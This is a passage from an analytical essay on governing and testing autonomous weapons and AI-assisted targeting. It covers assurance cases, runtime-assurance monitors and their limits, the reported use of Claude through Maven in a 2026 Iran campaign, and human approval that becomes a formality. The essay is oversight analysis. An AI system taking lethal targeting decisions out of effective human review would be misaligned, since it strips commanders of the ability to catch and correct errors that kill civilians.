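Haste is a more plausible worry. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the 90-day deadline might not leave time to analyse the risk to American troops, including from friendly fire. He added that the United States could lose the use of foreign bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego also asked what the department was doing to limit unintended harm to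 Americans and allies from a quick revision.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. A Senate committee approved a draft in June that would require ways to intervene in a system, enough data for operators to monitor it, and records of how it selected its targets. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository may help operators most, because crews could learn from rare faults that other units have met. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

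The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. As in the United States, the amount of involvement depends on the circumstances, and the policy does not require a person to approve each shot.

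Britain and the United States differ more over what they promise not to build. British governments have said they do not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, while American policy permits them. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is clear enough to debate, but a House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that Britain had no operational definition, which makes it hard to tell what the British promise excludes.

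Australian units do not yet have formal doctrine procedures for AI-assisted targeting, so an Australian Army article on The Cove offers draft ones.

### Assurance cases

None of these policies covers what a commander should do in a condition that nobody tested. An assurance case at least makes gaps in testing visible. It consists of a claim about a system, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind the argument, and any defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

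An army might claim that an armed ground vehicle will never fire outside its assigned area. The argument is that a separate device checks the vehicle's position and cuts power to the weapon near the boundary. The evidence includes a proof of the device's logic and 500 live trials. A reviewer then proposes a defeater: the enemy could jam the satellite signals that provide the position. Engineers reply that the vehicle can also navigate by measuring its own motion, with an error that grows by 10 metres a minute. If the device cuts the power 300 metres inside the boundary, the claim holds for 30 minutes without satellites.

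The army now has a narrower claim, and the crew has a rule to disarm the weapon after half an hour of jamming. The 500 trials alone would not have produced that rule if they all took place with good satellite reception.

But an assurance case is only as good as the search for defeaters, and the people who write it usually want the system to pass. British defence suppliers have had to write safety cases, a form of assurance case, for decades. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. It would help to fund an independent team to find defeaters and to require that crews receive the list of unresolved ones.

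### Certifying one task at a time

Armed forces qualify people by task. A pilot may be cleared to fly by day but not yet to refuel in the air at night. Task-based certification qualifies machines the same way, in line with the advice of Porter and colleagues to specify autonomy task by task. An army could certify an autonomous vehicle to follow a convoy on roads but not to drive cross-country, and keep target selection with a human.

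Approving a machine only for tasks on which it has been well tested lets a force use it for those tasks without treating the rest as tested. It also gives the operator a short list of approved tasks, which is easier to remember than a table of failure rates.

The comparison with pilots fails in two ways. An examiner who sees a pilot land safely in two crosswinds can reasonably assume the pilot can handle the winds between them, but that assumption may not hold for a learned component. Machines also don't detect when separate tasks conflict, as patrolling and being towed did for the drone boat in California. Certifiers therefore have to test transitions between tasks, and retraining a model should suspend every certificate that depends on that model.

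### Limits on place, time and target

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. These limits reduce harm even when nobody knows the failure rate.

If a weapon wrongly attacks a proportion p of the civilians it encounters, and it encounters N of them, the expected number of wrong attacks is

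N × p

Testing can measure p, the chance of a wrong attack in each encounter, and perhaps help reduce it. A commander can directly reduce N, the number of encounters. If p is 1 per cent, a week in a town with 1,000 encounters would produce about ten wrong attacks. An hour in an evacuated area with five encounters would produce an average of 0.05. Even if the tests were useless and p were 100 per cent, the weapon could wrongly attack no more than five people in that hour.

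The commander has to be right about N, and civilians do return to evacuated areas. An enemy who learns the boundary can also stay outside it. Limits on target type are weaker still, because the machine has to recognise the type. "Attack only tanks", for example, depends on the recogniser the testers were unsure about. "Attack only radars transmitting on these frequencies" is better because a simple receiver can check it, though someone could still place such a radar on a hospital roof.

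### Fielding in stages

A force can also begin with a few machines and add more as evidence accumulates. Suppose a fault appears once in 500 runs, each vehicle makes five runs a day, and engineers need a week after the first failure to find the cause. In that week, ten vehicles would make 350 runs and fail 0.7 times on average, while 200 vehicles would make 7,000 runs and fail 14 times.

The smaller fleet is safer but reveals faults more slowly. It would take about ten days to encounter this fault for the first time, while the larger fleet would take half a day. The ten vehicles would take nearly three years to encounter a fault that appears once in 50,000 runs, and by then the army would have fielded many more vehicles and probably updated the software. Staged fielding therefore protects people mainly from fairly common faults. An enemy may also hold back a good countermeasure until the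 whole force depends on the machine.

The directive supports this approach by requiring a monitoring regime before fielding and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. Experienced operators matter too, and the department may soon develop more of them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners for the new command were due to give the services directions on robotics career fields by 4 December. People who supervise such machines for a whole career would notice changes that a crew on a two-year posting might miss.

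### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance adds a simple, well-tested safeguard to a complicated system. A monitor measures how close the system is to a safety limit, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a backup controller then takes over and takes a safe action.

For a vehicle that must not cross a boundary, the backup controller can simply brake. The monitor has to switch while there is still room to stop, which is when the distance to the boundary falls to

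d = v × t + v² / (2b) + e

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the braking deceleration and e the largest error in the measured distance. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres, the monitor must switch at

5 + 12.5 + 3 = 20.5 metres

This formula doesn't include the learned component that drives the vehicle, so the vehicle would stop in time however well or badly that component worked. Testers can therefore concentrate on the brakes, the sensor and a few lines of code, all of which they know how to test.

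Engineers have to get the braking assumptions right. On ice, braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared, and a vehicle that switched to the backup 20.5 metres from the boundary would slide more than 30 metres past it. Engineers could set the rule for ice all year round, but the backup would then interrupt many safe manoeuvres on dry roads, and crews might look for ways to turn it off.

The same method works for collisions. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not react, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The safeguard on the X-62A test aircraft extends the idea to many other limits.

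A monitor can check distance and speed with a simple sensor, but it cannot check target identification this way because no sensor measures whether a person is a combatant. To check a recogniser's label, the monitor would have to recognise the target itself, and if engineers had a trustworthy way of doing that, they would use it as the recogniser. A second learned model could check each label, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

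The switching rule also fails. A vehicle approaches a boundary gradually, which gives the monitor some warning, but a recogniser's label can change from "truck" to "missile launcher" between one image and the next, and the recogniser may be just as confident in the wrong label. It is also unclear what the backup controller should do. Holding fire is safe when the target is a parked truck, but if the object is a missile heading for a ship, holding fire may kill the crew.

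A monitor can still enforce measurable limits around a targeting decision. It can block firing outside an area, after a deadline, or near the known position of a hospital. It might also flag images that look unlike the training data, although detectors of this kind miss some unfamiliar images and need testing themselves. These protections are worthwhile, but a person still has to judge whether an object inside the permitted area is a lawful target.

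### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known case of people making that judgment with the help of generative AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through Palantir's targeting platform, Maven Smart System. Citing the Washington Post, they write that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

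Accounts of the first day differ slightly. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks, which is a stronger claim than that it proposed 1,000 targets, since commanders may reject or postpone a proposal. Neither account describes the software firing weapons. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Much less is public about the human review. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The published accounts don't say how many reviewers there were, how long each had, what they could see besides the system's output, or how many recommendations they rejected. Without those details, outsiders can't fill in the table of careful and hurried reviewers for this campaign.

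These accounts also do not describe how Claude was tested inside Maven for choosing targets, though it may have been. Kane and Chaudhry describe a January strategy that favours speed. It told the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and set up a board that can waive testing requirements not fixed by law. They also cite a benchmark on which frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those results are a poor guide to targeting in Iran, because the system presumably worked from intelligence files there instead of memory.

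Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS, the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The NOTUS report does not establish that Claude or Maven proposed the target, and people have bombed the wrong building before because of old data. In 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American officials relied on faulty maps and databases.

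The strike is still relevant to human review. If an officer checks a recommendation against the database that produced it, the two will agree whether or not the database is right. To catch an error in the database, the officer needs a recent image or a colleague who knows the street, and neither more time nor a better model would help.

Directive 3000.09 may not cover such software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense from the reviewer's position, because a wrong coordinate kills the same people whether it came from a missile's seeker or an office computer, and the directive's rules on testing and training would be useful in both cases.

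### When approval becomes nominal

Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that people will keep approving targets long after they stop evaluating them. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

The arithmetic gives this argument some force. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single commander who had to approve them all would have no time to read the files, let alone question them. A team could spend ten minutes on each target, but that would take 167 hours of work, or 14 people on 12-hour shifts. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven that puts the accelerated rate at 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, the same 14 people would have two minutes for each target.

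A fast tempo alone does not prove that the review was a formality. Planners can examine fixed targets such as airfields months before a war, and a quick final check may then be reasonable. But even a careful early check becomes outdated when a building changes use, as the school shows. A high approval rate would not prove that reviewers had stopped checking either. The department could test whether they are checking by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise run at wartime speed and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 10 of 50, as the hurried reviewer did, the department should slow the process or hire more reviewers.

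Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can have the opposite effect. Operators may learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and work around it. The force would then lose the speed it had hoped to gain by cutting the testing.

### The case for letting machines decide

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who flew in the AI-controlled X-62A in 2024, argues, however, that machines can outperform human operators in some instances, as reported in *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026). If so, requiring human approval can lead to more deaths.

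People make terrible decisions in combat, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did despite correct information from Aegis. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. In a mass missile attack, there may be so little time that human involvement would only delay the response.

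If the 950 sound recommendations were to intercept incoming missiles, the careful reviewer would let 95 missiles through by rejecting 95 of them, and would stop 30 mistaken launches, some perhaps at friendly aircraft. A commander under such an attack could reasonably let the system fire without human approval. Human review becomes the better choice when missiles are rare and many friendly aircraft are flying, as they were over Iraq in 2003.

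Kendall is right that human approval has no special value if it makes the outcome worse, but whether people do worse depends on the task and has to be tested. The test should compare people and the system under the same conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive both, and should measure rare errors as well as average performance. It should also account for how errors spread, because a faulty model, unlike a single tired gunner, can repeat the same mistake on every vehicle that carries it.

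The evidence for delegating decisions to machines is strongest for tasks such as keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground or intercepting a missile over open sea, where testers can define success and people are too slow. The evidence is much weaker for deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer. People are bad at that too, especially when they are frightened, so a machine might one day do it better. Until testers can show that it does, a force that delegates the decision doesn't know how well the machine will make it, and no longer has a person who might notice a mistake.
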